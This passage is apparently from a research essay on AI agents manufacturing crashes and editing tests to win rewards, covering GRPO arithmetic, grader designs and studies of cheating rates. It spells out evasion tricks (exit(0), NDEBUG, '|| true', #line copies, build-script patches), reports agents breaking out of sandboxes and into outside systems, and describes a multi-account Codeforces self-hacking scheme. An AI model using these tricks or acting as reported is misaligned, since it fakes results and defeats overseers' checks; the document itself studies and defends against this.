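Training then compares attempts at the same task. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), starts from the advantage described earlier, the reward minus the group's average, and divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the formula for rewards of 0 or 1. If k of G attempts succeed, the average is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. For one tampered success in a group of 16, the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is √15/16, or about 0.242. The advantages are

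tampered success: (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ +3.87

each of the 15 failures: (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ −0.26

The update makes the tampering much more likely and each honest failure slightly less likely, however careful the search was. A lone honest success would also get +3.87, because the formula uses only the rewards. If the group contains one honest success and one tampered one, both get +2.65. The update would favour tampering even without dividing by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips that step and gives +0.94 and −0.06, which are in the same proportion.

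This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that the rates are the same for every task and that the reward is all or nothing. It also describes a single moment in training, so it can't predict how fast tampering will spread. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with a known loophole and measured when at least half of the attempts were exploiting it. Models that cheated more before training didn't always reach that point sooner, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (Prime Intellect, 2026) likewise argues that reward hacking depends on how training unfolds as well as on flaws in the reward.

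Two patterns in Deng and colleagues' data fit the arithmetic. Making more attempts at each problem could make the exploit take over sooner. At a tampering rate of 1%, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of containing a tampered one, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Training on easy problems first also tended to make the exploit take over sooner. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with the exploit.

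### Keeping edits away from the score

A benchmark's designers can deny the agent write access to stop it from manufacturing crashes. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark for open-ended bug discovery, restricts permissions on the task's folders to prevent cheating. The agent submits inputs through a tool that runs them on a prebuilt harness. Such limits need not make the task harder. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with tools, similar measures cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% and left the success rate almost unchanged.

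Agents that repair code or build unusual configurations need write access, but a grader can easily ignore their edits by scoring a separate copy. NIST found an example in its logs from two security benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. Agents received a copy of the target's source to study, while the scored target ran on a remote server. Some agents edited their copy to remove protections or make it easier to exploit. The edits never worked, because they didn't change the server. NIST presumes that the agents were trying to alter the remote version. This is some of the best public evidence that agents attempt such edits without being asked.

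### Netskope's separate grader

The network security company Netskope gave the grading to a second agent. Its *When Mythos Owns The Loop* (July 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to search for bugs in the open-source C and C++ libraries that the company's products use.

One copy of the model searches Netskope's version of a library for bugs in an isolated sandbox. It has to produce a package that anyone can run, because Netskope gives no credit for a written description of a bug. Three other copies then try to disprove the finding. One looks for a safeguard the search agent missed, another recalculates the overflow from the source, and the third checks whether the bug is already public. This last check found that nine supposedly new bugs were already known and patched.

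A fresh copy of the agent then grades the finding in a second sandbox. It receives only a build script and the input bytes, not the first agent's reasoning. It downloads the library's current code from the original project, builds it unmodified with AddressSanitizer and runs it on the input. It accepts the crash only if the stack frame where the invalid access happened is in the project's own source. Seventeen previously unreported bugs passed this check.

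This arrangement removes every change that exists only in the search agent's sandbox, such as a deletion of line 5 of parse_record, or environment variables and memory limits that the agent set during its session. The rule about the faulting frame also excludes a crash in the agent's own calling code.

But a build script can also change what is being tested. After downloading the library, it could apply a patch, switch to an older version or turn on debug assertions. It could also set ASAN_OPTIONS or lower a memory limit before running the input. Netskope's rule requires unmodified source, so the grader has to check the script or compare the source with the official version after the build. It is safer for the grader to use its own script, with a fixed version and fixed flags.

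Netskope also lists a C file as part of the package, although it then says that the grader receives only the script and the input. A library needs other code to call it, so the grader must receive the calling code in some form. If the agent wrote the calling code, that code can overstate the size of the input, as the 32-byte harness for parse_record did, and the faulting frame will still be in the library. The C file could even contain a faulty copy of parse_record and use C's `#line` directive to give the copy a different file name, so that the sanitizer report attributes the crash to record.c. Checking which compiled file the crashing function came from would expose the copy, but someone would have to review the C file to catch a wrong size.

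Sometimes the grader can't discard the agent's workspace, because the proof has to be a test inside the project. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles this case for firmware that verifies a computer's other software at start-up. The system compares the agent's workspace with the original and marks a proof as unverified if the agent changed anything except test code. A reviewing agent then rejects proofs that alter production code or imitate the target, and marks findings that depend only on debug-build behaviour as not exploitable.

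MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that the automated check is coarse. Rust projects often keep tests in the same file as production code, so an agent could get a production change past the check by adding it next to a test. The check also counts build files as test code, so only the reviewing agent can catch a changed compiler flag.

### Whether any attempt tries the edit

Training can only reinforce behavior the model already shows occasionally. In a run of a million attempts, tampering will occur about ten times if its chance per attempt is one in 100,000, but has only about a 0.1% chance of ever occurring if its chance per attempt is one in a billion. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models in the Qwen family were very slow to learn to exploit flawed programming tasks unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. In a related post, EleutherAI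 notes that very small rates are hard to estimate because many different texts would count as a hack.

Earlier training can supply the first examples of cheating, however. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and let them edit both the puzzle file and its test. Six of eight models never learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning with the resistant models, but first trained them to imitate solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, and about 1.2% of those passed by cheating. Several of the resistant models now learned to cheat, some in the great majority of attempts.

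An agent could learn to manufacture crashes by imitating transcripts that contain them. If a developer keeps every transcript in which a bug-finding agent produced an accepted crash, those transcripts will include any manufactured crashes that were accepted. Khalifa and colleagues found that removing the cheating examples before the imitation stage kept cheating near zero afterwards.

### Instructions that rule out shortcuts

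Developers can also try to prevent the first edit by prohibiting it. The prompt for *Antiproof* (2026), a system that writes proofs of exploitability, tells the agent not to edit the source and to measure success only with a supplied checker.

Based on its work with OpenAI's Codex, Trail of Bits recommends a more general approach: describe the desired outcome in as much detail as necessary, including what doesn't count as done, and say almost nothing about the method. The company's Kubernetes goal, for instance, excludes any finding that requires control of the source code. For parse_record, the goal could exclude any crash that disappears on the reference copy.

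Before a run, Trail of Bits has Codex look for ways a future model might satisfy the goal lazily, then revise the criteria to exclude them. If engineers discover other shortcuts later, they exclude those in the next version. Preventing some shortcuts requires a tool as well as a rule. One such tool, aicov, records which lines Codex has read.

In one of Trail of Bits' own examples, Codex sometimes returned with "no bugs found". The company treats that as an intermediate result and tells the agent to continue, which is sensible for a large program that the agent has only partly read. But parse_record has no bugs, so this instruction rules out the only correct answer, and an agent that can't give that answer may start editing to produce a crash. Brumley's training design avoids this by allowing the agent to report that there are no bugs. A goal could allow that answer once a tool such as aicov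 confirms that the agent has read the relevant code.

Instructions alone do not reliably prevent cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR in which adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate of reward hacking at 80%. Newer models may respond better. When Khalifa and colleagues added prohibitions to the prompt during training, cheating fell, but so did honest success, which fell to zero with the stricter wording.

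### When honest search is easy

An agent gains little by tampering if genuine crashes are easy to find. *MiMo-V2.6* notes that complex C and C++ projects contain dozens of crashes that an input can trigger, which is one reason Xiaomi rewards only the specified bug. Even when only the specified bug counts, tampering at a rate of 1% would account for about 1% of the rewards at the 83% success rate reported for Mythos on CyberGym.

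An agent may also earn the reward in an easier way without editing anything. In one of NIST's examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request that put a server into an infinite loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted this.

But developers have little reason to keep training a model on tasks it almost always solves, since it learns nothing from groups of attempts that all succeed. They are likely to move on to harder targets, where honest success is rare. Some of those targets will have no bug that the agent can find. On a function like parse_record, an agent that searches honestly never earns a crash reward, so every reward comes from tampering or an error in the grader.

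### Penalties that are too small

A developer who can detect tampering can also penalise it. In *Countdown-Code*, cheating always requires editing a file, so comparing the files before and after an attempt reveals it. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for a cheating attempt from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. This brought cheating below 20% while honest success continued to improve.

The same penalties could fail on hard bug-finding tasks because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose one of 16 attempts tampers and receives 0.25 instead of 1, while the others fail and receive 0. The average and standard deviation also shrink to a quarter, so the tampered attempt's advantage is still +3.87. If another attempt succeeds honestly and receives 1, that advantage falls to +0.70, which still encourages tampering. A partial penalty is therefore least effective on the tasks that need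 it most, where honest successes are rare.

A reward of 0 for tampering removes the incentive to tamper, and a negative reward discourages it. If one tampered attempt gets a reward of −1 and 15 honest failures get 0, the tampered attempt has an advantage of −3.87 and each failure has one of +0.26. But the developer must first detect the tampering, and Deng and colleagues warn that models trained against a monitor may learn to hide what they do. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

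### A learned habit or a misread task

An agent can also manufacture a crash without having learned to in training. It may misread the task and think it is allowed to change the target. Or it may find it can't complete the task honestly, as with the agents that built mock targets when the real software was unavailable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once gave a model a security task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

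NIST defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. That definition is right for deciding whether a score is valid, but the remedy depends on why the model cheated. A learned habit calls for changes to the training, a misreading calls for clearer instructions, and an impossible task calls for repairs to the task. The table shows what an investigator would expect to see under each explanation.

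| Comparison | Learned in training | Misread task | No honest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before and after training | Tampering increases | Little change | Little change |
| Clearer rules about edits | Tampering mostly continues | Tampering mostly stops | Uncertain |
| Version of the task with a findable bug | Tampering often continues | Tampering continues | Tampering mostly stops |
| Identical training with a grader that ignores edits | Much less tampering | Little change | Little change |

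These expectations aren't certain. For example, training could teach an agent to tamper only when a task is hard, and then even a learned habit of tampering would stop when there is a bug the agent can find. The last comparison gives the strongest evidence, because the two training runs differ only in whether they reward tampering.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran an experiment of this kind with small models and simple Python exercises. One group of models trained with about three tests per exercise, which accepted some wrong programs, and the other with about a hundred different tests. Under the weaker tests, wrong programs earned rewards from the start, but their share didn't grow over 400 training steps. Untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. These results suggest that the weaker tests rewarded mistakes the models already made, and that training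 didn't teach the models to exploit the tests.

The result is evidence that not every flawed reward teaches cheating. It may not apply to manufactured crashes, because each wrong program passes only the tests for its own exercise, whereas an agent that learns to delete bounds checks can do so on many targets.

An outside investigator without access to earlier versions of a model can still vary the wording of the task. In *A 10,000-Trial Taxonomy of What Makes LLM Agents Exploit Vulnerabilities*, every prompt told the agent to follow the rules, but Claude Sonnet 4 still exploited a planted weakness in 38–40% of trials when one added sentence presented the task as a puzzle. The paper attributes this to the model reinterpreting the task so that the exploit became part of it. Bug hunting already resembles a puzzle, so a bug-finding agent could plausibly misread its task in the same way. If a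 plainer description of the same task greatly reduces tampering, misreading is a likely cause.

The agent's own account is weaker evidence of why it cheated. Every model that AISI tested tried to cheat in its security tasks, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI accepts that some may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

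Repetition doesn't prove that a habit came from training either. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory that carried over between games. They often took several games to find a hidden file containing the solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Similarly, an agent that edits the target in ten consecutive tasks may have discovered the trick in the first one, if it can remember its earlier work.

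## How this compares with test editing by coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that writes or repairs software, usually for a grader that runs tests on the result. In test editing, the agent changes the tests or the way they run, which can get faulty code accepted. Researchers have counted cases of it in benchmarks and produced it in training experiments, while most evidence of manufactured crashes comes from single reports. If the two kinds of tampering are similar enough, the coding results could help predict how bug-finding agents behave.

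### Passing a test without repairing the program

Suppose that checksum, the function parse_record calls on line 8, wrongly leaves out the last byte. A coding agent has to repair it, and the project contains this test:

```
1  int main(void) {
2      uint8_t rec[] = {3, 1, 2, 3};       /* length 3, then 1, 2, 3 */
3      int sum = parse_record(rec, 4);
4      assert(sum == 6);                   /* 1 + 2 + 3 */
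5      return 0;
6  }
```

The faulty program returns 3, so the assertion on line 4 aborts the test. Every program gives the operating system an exit code when it ends, and 0 means success. The aborted test's exit code is nonzero, so the grader records a failure.

Instead of correcting `checksum`, the agent could change the expected value on line 4 from 6 to 3. It could skip the test by deleting line 4, returning before it or removing the file from the list of tests to run. It could also alter the test configuration by defining `NDEBUG` in the build settings, which removes the assertion, or by adding `|| true` to the test command, which makes the shell report success even if the test fails.

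Another trick leaves the test and its configuration alone. The agent adds one line to parse_record itself:

```
  7      memcpy(buf, data + 1, n);
+        exit(0);
  8      return checksum(buf, n);
```

The call ends the whole process with the success code, so the test never reaches its assertion. A grader that checks only the exit code records a pass.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) includes a policy for coding agents that lists other forms, such as catching and discarding the error that a failed check raises, or redefining the equality operator so that every comparison succeeds.

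### The same components, the opposite direction

Each of these edits has a counterpart in bug finding. The coding agent hides a failure, and the bug-finding agent creates one.

| Component | Coding agent | Bug-finding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Add exit(0) before the function returns | Add abort() before the copy |
| Build settings | Define NDEBUG so the test's assertion disappears | Remove NDEBUG so an assertion in the target fires |
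| Limits | Raise the time limit until slow code passes | Lower the memory limit until normal work fails |
| Test code or test harness | Change the expected sum from 6 to 3 | Declare 32 bytes for an 8-byte block |

The direction matters most when an agent damages something by accident. If a bug-finding agent deletes line 5 or line 6 of parse_record while experimenting, the function will crash on some file, and the agent may report that crash in good faith. A careless deletion in the source almost never makes a wrong program return the right sum, so a coding agent that cheats by editing the source has to choose its edit deliberately. Accidental deletions in test files do help a coding agent, because they remove checks that its program might fail.

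### Training with write access to the tests

Much recent work on the consequences of such cheating builds on MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) cites it for the finding that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment, in which a model that learned one narrow kind of misbehaviour also misbehaves in unrelated situations. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports a similar result from an August 2026 Anthropic study, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

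Wu and Tang studied how the cheating develops during training. They gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, write access to run_tests(), the function that tests their solutions to programming problems. The prompts never suggested using this access. A solution earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. Each training step used 256 attempts, 16 at each of 16 problems.

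Both models went through the same three phases in all five repeats:

1. For about ten steps, many attempts rewrote run_tests() but kept real checks in it, and the models' own solutions failed those checks.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After that they rewrote the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements that can't fail.

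After 200 training steps, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of new problems when it had write access, and Llama cheated on 78.9%. They had also become worse at programming. Without write access, they solved 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems, while the same models trained with tests they couldn't edit solved 15.2% and 6.8%.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because rewards for honest solutions were scarce. To test this, they capped the number of correct solutions per step that could influence training. As they lowered the cap from 50 to 10, both models returned to rewriting tests sooner. With easier problems and no cap, Phi-4-mini never went back to rewriting tests, though Llama still did.

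Wu and Tang's experiment was a deliberate stress test. They say that real coding systems don't typically give models write access to the evaluator, and that removing it is simpler than their own remedy, which penalises attempts according to the model's internal activity. Access also doesn't always lead to cheating, since most of the models in Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle experiment had it and didn't cheat.

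### How often coding agents tamper

Rates vary widely, partly because studies count different things. For *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team reviewed its Qwen-Turbo model's attempts to repair real software projects.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Tampered with the code that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampered with the tests' verdicts | 3.7% | 47.3% |
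| Retrieved a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The team had already closed several loopholes, and *The Verification Horizon* interprets the low pass rates when agents tampered as a sign that closing them made tampering less useful. But agents may tamper mainly on tasks they are already failing, in which case tampering could raise their chances of passing and still leave the pass rate below average.

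The benefit of copying was clearer. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models on several kinds of computer task at once. In one early run, 12.3% of attempts at a feature-writing task copied code that the designers had left in the environment, and those attempts earned 42.8% of the rewards. From these figures, an attempt that copied was about five times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't.

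Gomez gives the clearest count of edits to test files. The study used nine programming problems with known defects in their tests, such as a checker that accepts only one answer when the problem allows several. Eight models made five attempts at each problem under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 1,440 attempts. Software detected edits by comparing SHA-256 hashes of the test runner and the test data before and after each attempt. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it changes if any byte of the file changes.

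The comparison found test edits in 95 attempts, or 6.6% of the total. In 70 of them, the submitted solution was correct according to separate validators. In ten, a wrong solution passed the altered tests. The remaining 15 either failed despite the edit or could not be judged. Only three of the 95 submissions disclosed the edit. Two Gemini models made 85 of the edits, but the three OpenAI models ran without a text-editing tool, which may explain part of the difference.

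Gomez counts all 95 edits as reward hacking because the definition covers any change to the test files. The 70 correct solutions resemble the OpenSSL case, where fixing a faulty harness exposed a real bug.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with reward hacking in 314 of 456 agent runs (69%). The researchers selected these runs from more than 31,000 public ones on three benchmarks, and 383 came from a single benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3. They kept only runs with complete records and deliberately included cases in which someone had prompted the agent to cheat. The collection is useful for studying how agents cheat, but the 69% figure does not measure how often they do.

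The most recent comparison of models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, covers cheating in general. The security company tested 20 models on 25 scenarios and published the share of runs in which each one cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. According to InternetUA, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

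These figures are current, but they also count behavior other than tampering with a scorer. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. A low rate is therefore encouraging evidence about a model's general conduct, but it doesn't measure how often the model edits tests.

### Instructions and reporting channels

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested whether instructions reduce cheating. For each of 89 terminal tasks, they placed an admin/ folder in the agent's workspace with the reference solution, the tests and a note explaining what these files were for. Software recorded every access to the solution and test files, so the experiment mostly measures whether agents look up answers rather than whether they edit tests. The table shows the share of runs with at least one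 recorded access.

| Model | No instruction | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read admin/ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

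For four of the five models, a vague warning cut the cheating rate by roughly half and a specific prohibition brought it close to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more after the vague warnings. Roth and colleagues consider the vaguest warning the most realistic, because developers usually don't know in advance which shortcut an agent will find.

Developers of bug-finding agents have it easier because they can name the files that must stay unchanged, but they still have to word the rule carefully. GLM-5.2, told not to read the contents of admin/, reasoned that running the scripts inside it might be acceptable. Similarly, an agent told not to edit record.c could edit a copy and compile that.

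Gomez compared instructions with a tool that let the agent tell a human reviewer that a task or its tests seemed faulty. Cheating here includes hard-coding answers as well as editing test files.

| Intervention | Attempts that cheated | Attempts that edited test files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 35 of 360 |
| Short instruction in the prompt | 16.9% | 44 of 360 |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 22 of 360 |
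| Written policy | 9.7% | 23 of 360 |
| Policy and reporting tool | 5.3% | 15 of 360 |

The combination had no detectable effect on how many problems the models solved. Part of the fall in cheating may be due to chance, because Gomez dropped six models that had cheated in fewer than 8% of baseline attempts and then used the same baseline for the comparison.

The combination also reduced test-file edits less than the overall rates suggest. Hard-coded answers fell from 50 to 4, but test-file edits fell only from 35 to 15. Edits that let a wrong solution pass went from two to three. These counts are too small to show a trend, but they give no evidence that the combination prevents the most harmful edits.

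A reporting tool might still suit bug finding, where the agent could use it to report that a harness looks broken or that it has found no bug. In Gomez's study, 153 of 154 reports identified the actual defect. A report that parse_record has no bugs would be harder to verify, since the agent would have to rule out a bug for every possible input.

### Which checks carry over

Restoring the original files works against both kinds of tampering, but a coding grader can't restore everything. Let T(S, B, H) be 1 if source S, built and run with settings B, passes the test code H. A coding agent's success depends on test editing or changed settings if

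T(S₁, B₁, H₁) = 1 and T(S₁, B₀, H₀) = 0.

Both runs use the agent's source, S₁, because that is the work being graded. For a crash, the second run uses S₀ as well. In the *MACO-RL* runs, the researchers isolated the test files and restored them before scoring. This would undo a change of the expected sum from 6 to 3, but not the exit(0) call, which is in the source the agent is supposed to edit.

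Zheng and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. A task asked for a proof in Lean, a programming language whose kernel checks mathematical proofs. The grader applied the agent's patch and rebuilt everything from scratch, but the patch turned on an option, debug.skipKernelTC, that disabled the kernel's check. The agent received full marks for an invalid proof. Zheng and colleagues also found graders that loaded the agent's output with a Python function that can execute code contained in the file.

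A bug-finding agent can use these methods if it submits a program or a build script, but an agent that submits only an input file would have to exploit a flaw in the grader itself. The Lean case suggests that graders like Netskope's, which run a build script supplied by the search agent, could be vulnerable.

Zheng and colleagues examined 178 tasks in which an agent had cheated and worked out which standard protections would have prevented the cheating. Grading in a separate environment would have prevented it in 82–95% of the tasks affected by each of four problems: exposed answers, control over the grader's files, undeclared files in the submission and scores from an untrusted source. No protection would have helped when the grader treated an error as a pass or when its criterion was too weak.

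A coding grader can avoid the first of these by counting every crash, timeout and missing result as a failure. A crash oracle can't do that because it counts a crash as a success, even when a damaged library makes every run end in a segmentation fault. A control run provides some protection. The grader first runs a harmless file, such as a record of four ordinary bytes, and rejects the build if that crashes too.

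File hashes are more useful in bug finding than in coding because a bug-finding grader can usually check the whole reference copy, whereas a coding grader can check only files the agent has no reason to change. In both settings, comparing hashes only before and after a run misses any edit the agent made and then undid during the run.

Hidden tests, which the grader runs after the agent has finished, catch solutions that work only on the visible tests. Bug finding has no close equivalent, because a single input is enough to prove that a bug exists. Hidden tests may still miss the exit(0) call, which ends a hidden test as easily as a visible one. To catch it, the grader can require a result for every check and fail any program that stops early.

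Monitoring the agent's commands carries over to bug finding with few changes. In *The Verification Horizon*, a monitor searched each attempt for suspicious actions during training and reduced the reward when it found them. After training without the monitor, 28.6% of attempts on three coding benchmarks passed the tests but included a suspicious action. With the monitor, this fell to 0.6%, and the share that passed without a suspicious action rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But the same monitor was used to penalize cheating and to measure it, so any cheating it missed would count as honest success. A monitor for bug finding would have to look for compiler commands, changed environment variables and writes to the target.

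### How far coding results predict bug finding

Coding agents cheat more when they have fewer chances to succeed honestly, and bug-finding agents often have fewer still. Wu and Tang produced this effect by limiting the rewards for honest work, and Roth and colleagues also found more cheating on harder tasks. A coding agent whose test rejects correct answers is in much the same position as a bug-finding agent whose target has no bug, since neither can succeed honestly.

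A security incident at OpenAI in July 2026 fits this pattern. As Gomez recounts it, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation were given tasks that were impossible as configured. They looked for workarounds and eventually broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the evaluation's tasks but accounted for 93% of the discussion on a channel the agents had improvised.

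Controlled tests show that cheating is common in security work too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three prompts. With the baseline prompt, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The strictest prompt cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, a drop similar to those in the coding studies. As with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a warning had the opposite effect on four models, which cheated more.

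Coding agents may also treat editing the target as acceptable when they look for bugs, because of how they were trained. Their training rewards them for changing source code, often thousands of times, and at most teaches them to leave the tests alone. No study seems to have tested this.

The main reason for doubt is that a model's cheating rate on one coding benchmark barely predicts its rate on another. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78–100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task description, and on at most 2% in EvilGenie, the source of Gomez's nine defective problems. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four with the planted answers and least often on ImpossibleBench. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol also vary greatly from test to test. They include AISI's figure, as given in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model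 the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

| What the study measured | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating when tests contradict the task | 78–100% (range for four models) | Roth and colleagues |
| Opening planted answers, no instruction | 34.5% | Roth and colleagues |
| Cheating on nine problems with defective tests, no intervention | 13.3% | Gomez |
| Cheating in AISI's security tests | 12.6% | The Next Web |
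| Cheating on 100 EvilGenie samples | At most 2% | Roth and colleagues |
| Editing test files on the nine defective problems | 0 of 180 attempts | Gomez |

The kind of cheating also varies. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 models in AISI's tests mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models bypassed sandbox restrictions. Kouremetis saw models search for published solutions and read the answers from the evaluation's files. In all these cases the agent gets a real answer by forbidden means, whereas an agent that manufactures a crash fabricates the evidence. A model that readily does one may rarely do the other.

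Coding results therefore give good reason to expect a bug-finding agent to tamper when it can edit what the grader runs and honest success is rare. They are less useful for predicting how often it will tamper, and they don't justify applying a rate such as Gomez's 6.6% to manufactured crashes.

A version of Wu and Tang's experiment could measure that rate directly. A model would get write access to record.c instead of run_tests(), and the grader would compile the model's copy and reward any crash. If half the targets had a bug that the model could find and the other half had none, comparing the two halves would show how much the lack of an honest solution contributes to tampering.

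## Contest entrants who plant the bugs they find

People also plant bugs so they can report them. Many public examples come from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, some of which award points for breaking other entrants' programs.

### Points for breaking another program

In a Codeforces round, entrants write programs to solve given problems. During the round, the site runs each program on only a small number of tests, called pretests. It runs the full set of tests afterwards, so a faulty program can look correct for an hour or more.

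MikeMirzayanov, who runs Codeforces, published its default rules. An entrant whose solution has passed the pretests can lock it, giving up the right to revise it. The entrant may then read other people's solutions to that problem and submit an input on which one of them should fail. Codeforces calls this a hack. A successful hack earns the entrant 100 points, and an unsuccessful one loses them 50.

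In 2017, a participant explained on the site how to collect these points with two accounts:

1. Enter both accounts in the same round.
2. Solve an easy problem with the main account and lock it.
3. Submit a correct solution from the second account, with an exception for one secret input. The pretests almost certainly don't include that input, so the program passes.
4. Use the main account to "find" the secret input and collect 100 points.
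5. Change the secret input, resubmit from the second account and repeat.

The secret has to change because Codeforces adds each successful hack to the pretests for the account that was hacked. The participant assumed 30 seconds per cycle, which gives 180 hacks and 18,000 points in 90 minutes. Under the site's original rules, solving all five problems instantly would have earned 7,500 points.

A 2023 post by a user called Zaoly shows what such a program can look like. The problem was to count the positions at which a ten-letter word differs from "codeforces". The submitted program solved it correctly, apart from an exception that amounted to this:

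```
if (word == "xxxxxxxxxx") answer = -1;   /* should be 10 */
```

The successful hack was that one word. Zaoly suspected that one person controlled both accounts or that two friends had cooperated. The trick is the same as the chosen-input fault in parse_record.

The 2017 participant never collected the points. Administrators banned all but one of nearly 30 fake accounts after they had placed high in a lower-division round, a step towards getting enough of them into the top division. Commenters accused two other entrants of having carried out the scheme, one of them with 35 successful hacks.

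### Random rooms and their limits

Codeforces randomly divides the entrants in a round into rooms of about 40, and during the round an entrant can hack only people in the same room. The scheme therefore works only if both accounts are in the same room. The 2017 participant planned to ensure this by entering many accounts. Most top-division rounds at the time had at most 20 rooms, so with 21 accounts, at least two would have to share a room.

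Far fewer are usually enough. If each account is equally likely to land in any of 20 rooms, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of k accounts share a room is

P(k) = 1 − (19/20) × (18/20) × … × ((21 − k)/20)

For six accounts the product is about 0.44, so the chance is 56%. A commenter on the 2017 post pointed out that this is the birthday paradox.

The formula counts a match between any two accounts, which suited the 2017 plan because any of the fake accounts could win. Someone who wants points for one particular account needs another account to land in the same room, and the chance of that is only 1 − (19/20)^(k−1).

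| Accounts | Any two share a room | Main account shares a room with another |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 56% | 23% |
| 10 | 93% | 37% |
| 21 | 100% | 64% |

Larger rounds give better protection. A round with 12,000 entrants has about 300 rooms, so with 21 accounts there would be a 51% chance that any two share a room and a 6% chance that one shares a room with the main account. The real odds are slightly lower because rooms have a limited size and each account takes up a place.

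Another commenter suggested a way to use fewer accounts. Codeforces let people cancel their registration and register again during a round, which the commenter said put them in a new random room each time. With five accounts spread over 100 rooms, an entrant would need about 20 attempts to land in a room with one of them.

Rooms are one safeguard. The rules also ban deliberately hard-to-read code, so anyone in the room who opens the program can see the exception. Repeated hacks between the same two accounts stand out too. A commenter on the original Codeforces rules proposed allowing only one or two hacks per pair of accounts, which would limit the gain to 100 or 200 points for each extra account.

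### Planted bugs that earn nothing

The Educational rounds and the two lowest divisions have no rooms and give no points for hacks. Instead, according to qwexd's guide for newcomers, anyone can hack any solution for 12 hours after the contest. Users keep reporting planted bugs in these rounds. In 2019, nihal_47 accused one person of hacking their own second account about 12 times in an Educational round. In April 2025, akshar_ posted a program from a Division 3 round that stopped without answering if it received two particular strings in a row.

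Participants have offered several explanations:

- **They expected a reward.** In a thread that Schi2oid started in 2023, a participant wrote "I just see others do that" and thought it would earn points. When another user quoted the rule against multiple accounts, the participant apologised for having forgotten it.
- **They wanted a lower rating.** A reply to Zaoly suggested that some people lose points on purpose so that they can enter easier rounds.
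- **They wanted attention.** A reply to SakibSibly, who had reported "fake hacking", suggested that people do it to appear on the public list of hacks.
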